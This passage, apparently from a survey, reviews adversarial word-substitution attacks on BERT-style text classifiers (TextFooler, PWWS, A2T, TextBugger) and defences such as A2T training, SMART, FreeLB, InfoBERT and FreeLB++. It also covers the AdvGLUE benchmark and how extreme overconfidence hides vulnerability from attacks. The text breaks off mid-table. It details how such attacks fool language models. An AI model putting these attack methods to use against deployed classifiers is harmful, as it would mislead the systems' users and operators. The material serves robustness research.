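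After training, the attack success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons across two models, two training attacks, four datasets and four published attacks. But it fell by less than 5 points in 22 of those 59, and most of the attacks still succeeded most of the time. On SNLI, TextFooler fooled the A2T-trained BERT in 92.2% of attempts, and PWWS did so in 97.5%.

Yoo and Qi report relative changes in the attack's success rate, so the drop from 97.5% to 92.2% counts as a 5% improvement. The same drop means that the share of answers surviving the attack tripled, from 2.5% to 7.8%. Both descriptions are correct, but accuracy under attack was still only about 7%, which is poor protection for any practical purpose.

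In the other five comparisons the attack became more successful. The largest increase was on Yelp, where training BERT against A2T-MLM raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%. It also raised PWWS's rate from 67.9% to 72.2%. On IMDB, training against A2T-MLM raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 88.2% but lowered its rate against RoBERTa from 95.2% to 72.9%. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture, so it is hard to attribute this contrast to a difference in what they can represent. RoBERTa's different pretraining may matter, or the outcome may depend heavily on chance.

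There is some evidence that chance affected these results. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained BERT five times on each version of the MR data for *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, robustness varied considerably between random starting points and even between epochs of one run. Yoo and Qi ran each model three times, which reduces this problem, but the smallest changes are probably still within the noise. They also attacked 1,000 examples, which gives a success rate near 77% a standard error of about 1.3 points. That is larger than the whole effect of A2T training on the success rate of A2T-MLM for SNLI.

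The strong results on IMDB are also harder to attribute to transfer between attacks, because data augmentation without any attack gave similar protection. Training with back-translations lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1%, slightly further than training against A2T-MLM did (34.5%). SSMBA, an augmentation method that corrupts a text and repairs it with a masked language model, lowered it to 29.5%. SSMBA also protected BERT against A2T-MLM slightly better than A2T training did, lowering A2T-MLM's success rate from 76.6% to 59.6%.

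This general benefit is less reliable on small datasets. On MR, which has 8,500 training sentences, SSMBA raised A2T's success rate against RoBERTa from 18.6% to 21.8%. Yoo and Qi did not run the four published attacks on the models trained with back-translations or SSMBA, so it is unclear how much of the protection against PSO or TextFooler would have come from augmentation alone.

Text length may explain why IMDB and SNLI differ so much. A long review usually contains many signs of the writer's opinion, so a model that relies less on any one of them can withstand a few unfamiliar words. In an eight-word hypothesis, a single word often determines the answer. PSO may also have run out of queries on long reviews. Yoo and Qi limited each published attack to 5,000 queries, and searches that maintain many candidate texts tend to need a lot of them. A modest gain in robustness could then make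 the attack fail just by increasing the number of queries it needs.

### Stricter limits on meaning

A2T and TextFooler take replacements from the same word vectors, but TextFooler's limits are much looser, which may explain why its success rate on SNLI fell by only 5 points. TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word, compared with A2T's 20, and may replace any number of words. Jin and colleagues report that it changed 18.5% of the words on SNLI. They give its minimum cosine similarity between words as 0.7, while the re-evaluation by Morris and colleagues gives 0.5. Both are lower than A2T's minimum of 0.8.

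In the re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues tried to find out which limits actually preserve meaning. They showed people original and altered texts side by side and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They wanted an average of at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

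Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings. Their judges rated each altered sentence as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and the average score on MR was 0.91 out of 1. In the re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues argue that this kind of question makes the attacks look better than they are, since two sentences that differ in one word look similar even when that word reverses the meaning.

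To find better limits, they first asked people whether replacing one word with another would preserve the meaning of a sentence, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the two words. This led them to a minimum of 0.9. With that limit in place, they generated texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per level. People on average agreed that meaning was preserved at 0.98. They added a grammar checker and called the resulting attack TFAdjusted. Its search was the same as TextFooler's, but its success rate against ordinary BERT models was far lower:

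| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

On SNLI, stricter limits therefore reduced the attack's success rate by 87 points without robustness training, while A2T training reduced TextFooler's success rate by 5 points. Most of TextFooler's successes depend on changes that TFAdjusted does not allow. Some of those changes are harmless, because strict limits also exclude good synonyms, but many alter the meaning.

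Removing the limit on word similarity raised TFAdjusted's success rate on SNLI the most, from 7.2% to 69.8%. Removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 31.2%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 9.0%.

The search method had a much smaller effect than the limits. On MR, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 95.0% of attempts under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% under TFAdjusted's, while TextFooler's greedy search succeeded in 91.1% and 10.6%. Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than those reported for the genetic attack, but that advantage came from TextFooler's looser limits. With equal limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

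The same confusion can affect a cross-attack table. A model trained under strict limits may resist every substitution that preserves meaning and still do badly against TextFooler. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes a related criticism, that attack success rate is a fundamentally flawed measure because it obscures how well an attack preserves meaning. A fairer test of Yoo and Qi's models would also include human checks of the altered texts and an attack with TFAdjusted's limits.

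A2T falls between the two versions of TextFooler in strictness. Yoo and Qi cite the re-evaluation as the basis for their thresholds, but they require a similarity of only 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, while the re-evaluation requires 0.9 and 0.98. They also measured sentence similarity with a different network, so the sentence thresholds are not directly comparable. Some of A2T's altered texts probably change the meaning as well.

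### Direct training against TextFooler

Training on TextFooler's own examples also gave BERT little protection against TextFooler, which makes the weak transfer from A2T less striking. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, this training raised accuracy on SNLI under TextFooler from 4.0% to 8.3%. Yoo and Qi did not train a model this way, but their figures imply that A2T training raised accuracy from about 2% to about 7%. The experiments differ in other respects, but on this evidence training against A2T protected BERT about as well as training against TextFooler itself.

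Even that small direct gain may not be reliable. In the re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues used the 9,595 MR training sentences to generate 7,382 successful alterations with TextFooler and 825 with TFAdjusted. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT for ten epochs. Averaged over five runs, neither set significantly changed robustness to either attack. TextFooler's examples lowered clean accuracy, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model and seen an improvement by chance.

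Yoo and Qi did clearly improve robustness to their own attack on MR, from 20.9% to 13.2%. One likely reason is that they used the current model to generate new alterations before each adversarial pass. The two earlier experiments used a fixed collection of alterations that had fooled an ordinary BERT. A model can learn to classify those correctly and still be vulnerable to others, much as the translation model learned a fixed list of misspellings.

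Producing more alterations per pass did not always help. Yoo and Qi tried different amounts on IMDB, up to one alteration per training review, and the model was most robust when alterations equaled 20% of the reviews. This fits the distinction between the size of an invariance set and its range, because extra examples from A2T enlarge the set without adding new kinds of change.

### What could explain the gaps

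The results on SNLI fit the narrow-set explanation reasonably well. BERT became much more robust to the substitutions A2T allows, but not to those that only TextFooler, PWWS or the masked language model would propose. The protection also held on IMDB when A2T had 2,000 queries instead of the 200 it had during training, so the model had not just learned to resist a short search. But the same pattern would appear if the other attacks succeeded mainly by changing the meaning. In that case the model might be invariant to about as many rewordings as it should be, and the problem would lie in the attacks.

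An attack can also have a low success rate because its search missed changes that would have worked. On SNLI, A2T fooled the ordinary BERT in 53.3% of attempts, and the A2T-trained model misclassified 44% of stored alterations that had fooled the ordinary BERT. This suggests that at least 23% of the examples (44% of 53.3%) have an alteration that the trained model gets wrong, but a new A2T attack on that model succeeded on only 15.6%. Part of the difference may come from examples that the trained model misclassified before they were altered. The rest could arise if training changed the model's confidence in ways that steer the search away from changes that work.

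On SNLI, training BERT against A2T reduced PWWS's success rate by only 1 point. The reduction should have been larger if BERT had learned to recognise an artifact shared by many substitution attacks, such as rare words, so it seems to have learned little from any shared artifact there. On IMDB the reduction was 17 points, which could come from a shared artifact, from overlapping synonyms or from reduced reliance on single words.

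Yoo and Qi looked for another explanation in how the model represents text. BERT represents a whole text as a single vector, from which the final layer predicts the label. After A2T training, the vectors of original and altered texts were closer together on average for all six attacks. They infer that training teaches the model to represent the two versions more alike. But training may have drawn all the vectors closer together, so the result would be stronger evidence of invariance if it included a comparison with unrelated texts.

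These results do not show that BERT's architecture prevents wider protection. The same network learned to resist either A2T or A2T-MLM when trained against it, though some of the gain against A2T-MLM may come from ignoring changes that matter. RoBERTa showed the same pattern on SNLI, where training against A2T cut that attack's success rate from 48.4% to 8.3% but A2T-MLM's only from 78.6% to 76.5%. Yoo and Qi did not train a model against both attacks at once, which would have been a more direct test. Every attack they ran replaces words one for one, so even the strong transfer on IMDB does not show that a model trained against A2T could handle a reordered sentence or a paraphrase.

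## The AdvGLUE benchmark

Yoo and Qi tested their models only against attacks that replace words one for one. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed set of 4,978 test inputs that covers a wider range of changes, including typos, reworded sentences, distracting additions and examples written by people. Researchers train a model on ordinary data and then measure its accuracy on these inputs.

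Wang, Xu and colleagues used AdvGLUE to test three robustness training methods, SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT. SMART and FreeLB make small changes to the word vectors, and InfoBERT limits how much information those vectors carry. None of them trains on altered text. The results therefore show whether robustness to small numerical changes inside a model carries over to changes of wording, not whether training against one kind of rewording protects against another.

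### Five tasks and fourteen attacks

GLUE is a collection of nine tests of language understanding, and AdvGLUE adapts five of them. Earlier experiments also used two of the five, SST-2 and MultiNLI. RTE is an inference dataset much smaller than MultiNLI, with two labels, entailment and not entailment. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

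Of the fourteen attack methods, five change words, five change or extend whole sentences, and four are sources of examples that people wrote or built from templates. CheckList and StressTest each count twice because they supply both distracting additions and template examples.

| Kind of change | Source | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Words with similar vectors | TextFooler | 431 |
| Typos | TextBugger | 933 |
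| Words that fit the context | BERT-ATTACK | 324 |
| Words with matching HowNet labels | PSO | 496 |
| Mixed word changes | CompAttack | 362 |
| Syntactic changes | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 |
| Distracting additions | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 |
| Time and negation | CheckList | 303 |
| Numerical reasoning | StressTest | 194 |
| Inferences written to fool a model | ANLI | 193 |
| Misleading answer sentences | AdvSQuAD | 57 |

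TextBugger finds the important words and misspells them, for example by adding a space, swapping two letters or turning "foolish" into "fo01ish". SCPN is a neural network that rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern. T3 changes the vector that represents a whole sentence and generates new text from the changed vector. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rewriting rules. The distracting additions are random web addresses, user names and phrases such as "and true is true". AdvSQuAD pairs Jia and Liang's questions with their distracting sentences, so the right label is always that the sentence doesn't answer the question.

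The automatic attacks need a model to attack. Wang, Xu and colleagues used three surrogates, meaning stand-ins for the models that others would later test: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a combination of several RoBERTa models. They attacked texts from the GLUE development sets and then filtered the results:

1. An input that fooled one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
2. A word attack could change at most 15% of the words. For syntactic changes, they kept the inputs that an automatic measure rated most similar to the originals.
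3. Five people labelled each remaining input, and at least four had to agree.
4. The majority's label had to match the original label.

The annotators first had to label at least 85% of a batch of unaltered examples correctly. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not have annotators check the distracting additions or the human-written examples, because they considered them already valid. Some selection probably still took place, since RoBERTa gets only 42% of the inputs with distracting additions right, and the examples of this kind printed in the paper fooled all three surrogates.

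### Reasons for rejecting attack outputs

Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that about 90% of attack outputs either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators. Their own breakdown for the five word attacks does not support this. These are the shares of successful attack outputs that each filter removed, averaged over the attacks:

| Task | Did not fool all surrogates | Too many changed words | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Kept |
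|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62% | 16% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| MultiNLI | 41% | 39% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
| RTE | 56% | 21% | 7% | 6% | 10% |
| QNLI | 64% | 19% | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| QQP | 51% | 34% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

AdvGLUE's filters removed an average of about 93% of the attack outputs. Of all outputs, 55% failed because they did not fool all three surrogate models, which does not mean the text was flawed, and 26% failed because they changed too many words. Annotators rejected only 12%.

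But the annotators saw only the 20% or so that had passed the first two filters. They rejected 63% of those, because they disagreed with each other on 40% and gave another 23% a different label from the original. This is still a poor result for the attacks, and it fits the evidence from Morris and colleagues' re-evaluation that many successful substitutions alter the meaning.

The 63% may differ from the share of invalid texts among all the outputs. When an attack changes the correct answer, all three surrogate models are likely to change their predictions, so the first filter probably increased the share of such texts. The limit on changed words probably reduced it.

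Annotators also disagree about unaltered texts, so disagreement does not prove that an attack spoiled the text. On unaltered MultiNLI examples, individual annotators gave the official label 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, at least four out of five would agree on that label for only about 75% of examples. To measure the damage from the attacks, Wang, Xu and colleagues would have needed to put some unaltered texts through the same filter.

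Some bad labels remain after filtering. One published example pairs "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" with "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", originally labeled as different in meaning. An attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?", but the benchmark kept the label, so it counts a model as wrong if it now treats the two questions as equivalent.

Typos survived the filters much better than synonyms. On MultiNLI, TextBugger fooled the surrogates in 69% of its attempts and TextFooler in 62%. After filtering, these rates fell to 8.9% and 1.6%. Annotators also agreed more often about the misspelled texts, probably because a typo usually leaves the intended word recognisable. Typos are therefore the largest group of word changes in AdvGLUE.

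AdvFever's rewriting rules fooled the surrogates in less than 7% of attempts on every task, so nearly all the syntactic changes in the benchmark come from SCPN and T3. Both generate new text and may change words as well as their order, so accuracy on these examples doesn't measure robustness to reordering alone.

### SMART

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, wanted to stop large pretrained models from overfitting when they learn a new task from few examples. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever a tiny change in the word vectors changes the model's answer. For each batch of training texts it proceeds as follows:

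1. Add small random numbers to the word vectors.
2. Compare the label probabilities for the original vectors with those for the shifted vectors.
3. Move the shifted vectors in the direction that increases the difference, keeping every coordinate within 0.00001 of its original value.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the remaining difference.

For classification, the difference between two sets of probabilities P and Q is D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P), where D(P‖Q) is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over the labels. Suppose a model rates a review 90% likely to be positive, but only 60% likely after the shift. The label is still "positive", but the penalty is about 0.54, compared with zero if the probabilities had not changed. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model can lower it by giving stable answers, even wrong ones.

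SMART also penalises the model for moving too far from an average of its own recent versions. On MultiNLI, BERT's clean accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary training and 85.6% with SMART. It fell to 84.8% without the stability penalty and to 85.4% without the second penalty, so most of the gain came from the stability penalty.

Jiang and colleagues tested robustness on ANLI, a collection of examples that people wrote over several rounds to fool successively stronger models. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. But the training data included other ANLI examples, so this result doesn't show how the model would do on unfamiliar kinds of altered input.

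### FreeLB

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, also set out to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Their method searches for a shift δ of the word vectors that makes the model's loss larger. It starts from a small random shift and repeats the step

δ ← Π(δ + s·g/‖g‖),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and s is the length of a step. The operation Π shrinks δ if its total length exceeds a limit ε. Unlike SMART's penalty, this loss uses the correct label, so the model learns to give the right answer after the shift.

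The calculation that produces g also produces the gradient for the model's parameters, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB saves that second gradient at every step and updates the model with the average at the end. With three steps, the model learns from three shifted versions of each text. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes the same kind of steps but trains the model only on the last version.

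FreeLB raised BERT's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues measured robustness without a text attack, by searching for the small shift in the word embeddings that increased the loss most. On RTE, the median increase was 0.00051 for ordinary RoBERTa and 0.00030 after FreeLB training.

An attack on word vectors can produce vectors that belong to no word, but it is strictly stronger than an attack on text only if it can also reach the vectors of actual replacement words. If ε, which limits the size of the shifts, is small, they may not reach even the nearest synonym. A model could then resist all of them and still change its answer when one word changes.

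### InfoBERT

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, started from the idea that a model is vulnerable because its word vectors carry more information than the task needs. They use mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Training tries to maximise

I(Y; T) − nβ·Σ I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) + γ·Σ I(Tₖ; Z).

Y is the label, Xᵢ is one of the n words, Tᵢ is its vector, T is the full set of word vectors, and Z is a vector for the whole sentence. β and γ weight the two added terms. None of the quantities can be computed exactly, so the method uses estimates and bounds.

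The first term rewards word vectors that help predict the label, and in practice it becomes the ordinary loss. The second penalises vectors that contain too much information about exactly which word they represent. If a task depends only on whether a word is favourable, this penalty discourages the model from distinguishing "perfect" from "spotless".

The third term covers only selected words. InfoBERT computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each word vector and ranks the words by gradient size. It excludes the words with the largest gradients because an attack could exploit them, and it excludes those with the smallest, which are often punctuation or words like "the". A typical setting keeps words between the 50th and 80th percentiles, about three in a ten-word sentence. InfoBERT then trains the sentence vector to share more information with these words than with the others.

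Wang, Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap between performance on original and altered texts. This limit falls as the word vectors contain less information about the words, but it includes a constant that doesn't fall with it, so the proof doesn't guarantee a small gap. The proof also assumes that an attack replaces words one for one and that each new word's vector is close to the old one's.

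SMART and FreeLB also keep the number and order of the vectors fixed. If these methods protect only against the kinds of changes used in training, they should help most when words are replaced with similar ones and least when text is added.

### Average scores

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained each model on the ordinary GLUE data and tested it on AdvGLUE. Each score below is an average over the five tasks. The MultiNLI score is itself an average over two test sets, and the QQP score is the average of accuracy and F1, a measure that focuses on finding the equivalent pairs.

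| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| DeBERTa, no robustness training | 92.67 | 60.86 |

SMART raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by 3.50 points. (Wang, Xu and colleagues give 3.71 in their text, which doesn't match their table.) FreeLB made almost no difference, and InfoBERT lowered the score by 4 points. SMART lowered BERT's score from 33.68 to 30.29.

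The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Test inputs | RoBERTa | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,420 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| MultiNLI | 1,864 | 45.2 | 40.8 | 29.6 | 45.8 |
| RTE | 304 | 45.4 | 70.4 | 62.2 | 39.5 |
| QNLI | 968 | 52.5 | 52.2 | 62.3 | 54.9 |
| QQP | 422 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 36.6 | 42.4 |

SMART's gain comes mostly from RTE, the smallest task, where it answered 76 more inputs correctly. Without RTE, its average would be 49.5, about 2 points below RoBERTa's. RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and SMART also raised clean accuracy on RTE from 86.6% to 91.0%. Better learning from a small dataset could explain part of the gain on altered text.

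FreeLB's average is almost the same as RoBERTa's because big gains on RTE and QNLI offset big losses on MultiNLI and QQP. InfoBERT's clean accuracy on RTE was only 74.0%, which suggests that training went badly on that task. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried many settings for the three methods but list only one for ordinary RoBERTa. If this difference had any effect, it should favour the three methods. They don't report how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

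DeBERTa scored over 10 points higher than RoBERTa without any robustness training, and it did better on all eleven kinds of change. Both are transformers, but DeBERTa represents a word's position separately from its content, so its better results could support the architecture explanation. However, its pretraining also differs, and the filter may have put RoBERTa at a disadvantage.

### Scores by kind of change

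The next table shows RoBERTa's score on each kind of change and the difference that each method made, in percentage points:

| Kind of change | RoBERTa | SMART | FreeLB | InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar vectors | 56.5 | +6.4 | −4.6 | −1.1 |
| Typos | 57.2 | +0.8 | −4.0 | −1.4 |
| Context | 60.5 | +4.6 | −7.6 | −1.5 |
| HowNet | 49.8 | +12.8 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| Mixed word changes | 55.9 | +5.5 | −3.7 | −0.4 |
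| Syntactic changes | 50.5 | +4.8 | +0.3 | −5.9 |
| Distracting additions | 41.9 | −1.8 | −4.2 | −10.4 |
| Time and negation | 37.8 | +1.5 | +29.1 | −3.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | 28.4 | 0.0 | −4.6 | +13.9 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | −1.0 | +12.4 | −2.1 |
| AdvSQuAD | 35.1 | −3.5 | +29.8 | +8.8 |

At first sight, SMART's results fit the narrow-set explanation. SMART helped most with substitutions of related words and hardly at all with typos. It slightly worsened performance on distracting additions, which its training does not cover.

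There are two reasons to doubt this reading. First, each score gives every task equal weight, so the 27 RTE inputs with HowNet substitutions count as much as the 175 from SST-2. SMART's general improvement on RTE therefore raises its scores on word and syntactic changes, but not on the last four groups, which contain no RTE inputs. Second, the pattern didn't recur with BERT, where SMART lowered the score on HowNet substitutions by 0.6 points and on syntactic changes by 4.1.

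FreeLB shows almost the reverse pattern. It also trains on shifted word vectors, but it did worse than ordinary RoBERTa on four of the five kinds of word change. It did much better than RoBERTa on AdvSQuAD and on time and negation. Nothing in the method suggests why it should help with distracting sentences.

AdvSQuAD has only 57 inputs, so SMART's loss of 3.5 points amounts to two answers. FreeLB's gain amounts to 17 answers, which is harder to dismiss as chance, but all 57 inputs have the same correct label. A model that tended to predict that label would do well without understanding the sentences any better. The examples about time and negation come from templates, so a model may get many of them right or wrong together, and the effective number of tests is smaller than 303.

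### The objection to filtering against particular models

Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 inputs wrong, with 40 errors in common. On a test set made from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. The second model scores higher even though it isn't more robust, because only the first model's errors were used to choose the test. Wang, Xu and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which they attribute to Bowman and Dahl. It holds that a model could top the AdvGLUE ranking just by making different errors from the surrogate models used to build the benchmark.

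Selecting examples this way can also push scores below chance. MultiNLI has three labels, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, but BERT scored 28%. On SST-2, guessing would be right 50% of the time, but BERT scored 33%. Wang, Xu and colleagues take such results as a sign of vulnerability. But BERT was one of the surrogates, so the benchmark consists largely of inputs that a very similar model had already got wrong. The BERT they tested came from a new training run, which is probably why it didn't do even worse.

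Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of model matters when researchers filter a test set. They took four ordinary datasets and 18 models. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations, removed the test examples that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until they found few more to remove.

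Filtering with stronger models left harder test sets. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest filter. The models' ranking also changed depending on which model was used as the filter, especially on the two inference datasets. Phang and colleagues point out that this could happen even if the filtering were fair, because small differences in the number of correct answers change the ranking when all the scores are close together. But models that shared the filter's pretrained network did much worse on the filtered data, which chance would not explain.

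Phang and colleagues also found that filtering selected too many examples on which annotators disagreed. AdvGLUE largely avoids this problem for its automatic attacks by requiring four out of five annotators to agree. It doesn't avoid the other two problems, although its filter differs in using altered texts and several surrogate models at once. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same bias in datasets that people wrote to fool a model, including ANLI, which supplies part of AdvGLUE.

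Wang, Xu and colleagues required an input to fool all three surrogates so that the benchmark would expose weaknesses that models share. They also chose a fixed collection so that people could check every label, since attacks run afresh on each model can produce many wrong labels. The team cites one attack for which only 65.5% of the altered texts were valid.

*Adversarial GLUE* argues that careful filtering answers the objection that its examples exploit weaknesses specific to the surrogate models used to create them. It cites ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate and was pretrained differently, but averaged only 41.7 on AdvGLUE, well below RoBERTa. That low average comes entirely from two tasks. On the other three, ELECTRA did as well as RoBERTa or better. It scored about 17% on MultiNLI, half of what guessing would give, and 23% on RTE. RTE has two labels, so reversing all of ELECTRA's answers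 would have given 77%. Scores this far below chance could reflect a weakness shared with the surrogates, but a fault in how ELECTRA was trained or scored should be ruled out first.

The comparison between SMART and ordinary RoBERTa has the same problem on a smaller scale. The filter selected inputs that ordinarily trained RoBERTa models got wrong. SMART starts from the same pretrained network but trains it differently, so it probably makes somewhat different errors, which could raise its score a little even if it were no more robust.

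AdvGLUE is also an easier test than a fresh attack in one respect, because its inputs don't adapt to the model. Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained model, for example, classified most stored attack texts correctly on IMDB, but most new attacks still succeeded.

### FreeLB++ and the size of the permitted change

Li, Xu and colleagues, who had used separate synonym lists to show how much some defences depended on the attacker's list, also ran fresh attacks on models trained with FreeLB. They suspected that its limit on the size of the shift was too strict. With a limit of 0.01, more steps achieve little, because any step that goes past the limit is pulled back. They removed the limit and raised the number of steps to 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB. Each step can then lengthen the shift by up to one step length, so the number of steps determines how far it can go.

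They called the new version FreeLB++. All the models in the next table are based on BERT, and the figures show accuracy under attack:

| Data and attack | Ordinary training | FreeLB | FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 19.1% | 31.6% | 51.5% |
| AG News, TextBugger | 23.5% | 32.9% | 55.9% |
| AG News, BERT-ATTACK | 27.2% | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 10.3% | 29.4% | 45.3% |
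| IMDB, TextBugger | 5.3% | 22.9% | 42.9% |
| IMDB, BERT-ATTACK | 5.8% | 21.7% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did better than FreeLB in five of the six comparisons, usually by 16 to 23 points, and clean accuracy rose slightly on both datasets. It also did better under TextFooler on AG News than SAFER had with the attacker's own synonyms (46.6%), although FreeLB++ uses no synonym list.

Taking more steps also means training on more shifted versions of each text, so the wider search might not be the only cause. Li, Xu and colleagues varied the limit in a separate comparison, and FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 30.5% with a limit of 0.01 to 36.1% with 0.1 and 45.8% with no limit. This is good evidence that the original method gave weak protection because it trained on too small a region around each text. The network was the same throughout, so BERT's architecture did not prevent the improvement.

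Earlier experiments suggested that the range of an invariance set matters more than its size. Here a larger set helped, probably because enlarging it also changed what it contained. A very small region around a word's vector may contain no other word's vector, so a model can learn to ignore every shift within the region without learning to handle any real substitution. A larger region can include the vectors of similar words. It still contains no text with an added sentence or a different word order, and Li, Xu and colleagues did not test those changes.

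Allowing larger shifts in word vectors during training did not help against every substitution. Under BERT-ATTACK on AG News, accuracy was 43.6% with the strictest limit on shift size and 42.5% with no limit. BERT-ATTACK chooses words that fit the context, but their meanings and vectors can be quite different from those of the original words. Training on larger shifts in the direction that raises the loss does not necessarily prepare a model for those particular words.

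The original FreeLB raised accuracy under fresh TextFooler attacks by 12 points on AG News and 19 on IMDB, but lowered accuracy on AdvGLUE's TextFooler inputs by almost 5 points. The two tests use different base models and tasks, and AdvGLUE removed many of the texts whose meaning had changed. Running FreeLB and FreeLB++ on both tests with the same base model would show whether FreeLB++'s wider search also helps on substitutions that people have checked.

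A region can also be too large. Clean accuracy was highest with about 5 steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 for FreeLB++ and then fell. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that after too many steps the shifted vectors no longer resemble the original text. The model then learns to give the same label to inputs that may mean something else.

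## Robustness gains that came from miscalibrated confidence

Most of the attacks described so far use the model's confidence to decide which word to change next. If the confidence stops responding to small changes, the attack can't use it to choose words. The model then scores well even though the rewordings that fool it still exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that some robustness training has this effect, and they call the gain an illusion of robustness.

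### How temperature hides the effect of a change

A classifier first gives each label a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits l₁, l₂ and so on into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T).

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so temperature affects the model's confidence but not its predicted label. A low temperature pushes the top label's probability towards 100%, and a high one brings the probabilities of all the labels closer together. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

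With two labels, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)), where m is the margin between the two logits and T is the temperature. Suppose T is 1, a review has a margin of 20, and TextFooler deletes a word to measure its importance. The margin falls to 18, and the confidence falls from 0.999999998 to 0.999999985. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds both numbers to 1, so TextFooler assigns the word an importance of zero. It does the same for every word whose deletion leaves the margin above about 17.3.

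At a temperature of 10, the two confidences are 0.881 and 0.858, a difference of 0.023. If deleting another word lowers the margin only to 19.5, the difference is 0.005. The attack can now rank the first word as more important.

Rounding also affects the choice of replacements. If the confidence rounds to 1 after every replacement, TextFooler can't pick the one that lowers it most, so it can't build up small reductions word by word.

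Raina and colleagues had TextFooler rank the words in film-review sentences twice, once using a model with normal confidence and once after making the same model extremely overconfident. The two rankings would match if the arithmetic were exact, because a smaller margin always means lower confidence when there are two labels. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, was only 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

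Extremely low confidence also interferes with attacks, though less. A very high temperature brought the model's average confidence down to 50.00007%. Near that value, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so only about a dozen of them lie between 0.5 (50%) and the average.

### Defences that lost their gains

In their main tests, Raina and colleagues used DeBERTa on the MR film-review sentences, with four attacks: BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug. They first made an ordinary model deliberately overconfident by enlarging its logits, then tested a defence called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which had shown promise on images. For each text, DDi finds several damaging shifts of the word vectors and combines their gradients into one update meant to help against all of them.

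DDi also rescales every combined gradient to a length of 1. This step, called gradient normalisation, caused overconfidence. DDi models had an average confidence of 99.97%, compared with 97.1% for ordinary training, and the difference disappeared without normalisation. An ordinary model trained with normalised gradients became just as overconfident. Gradients usually shrink as a model fits its training data, so normalisation probably lets training keep pushing the logits apart.

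To remove the effect, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the correct labels of a validation set the highest probability. They ran each attack on the model with its logits divided by that temperature, then tested the altered texts on the original model. Any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, since both predict the same labels. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after this recalibration:

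| Training | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
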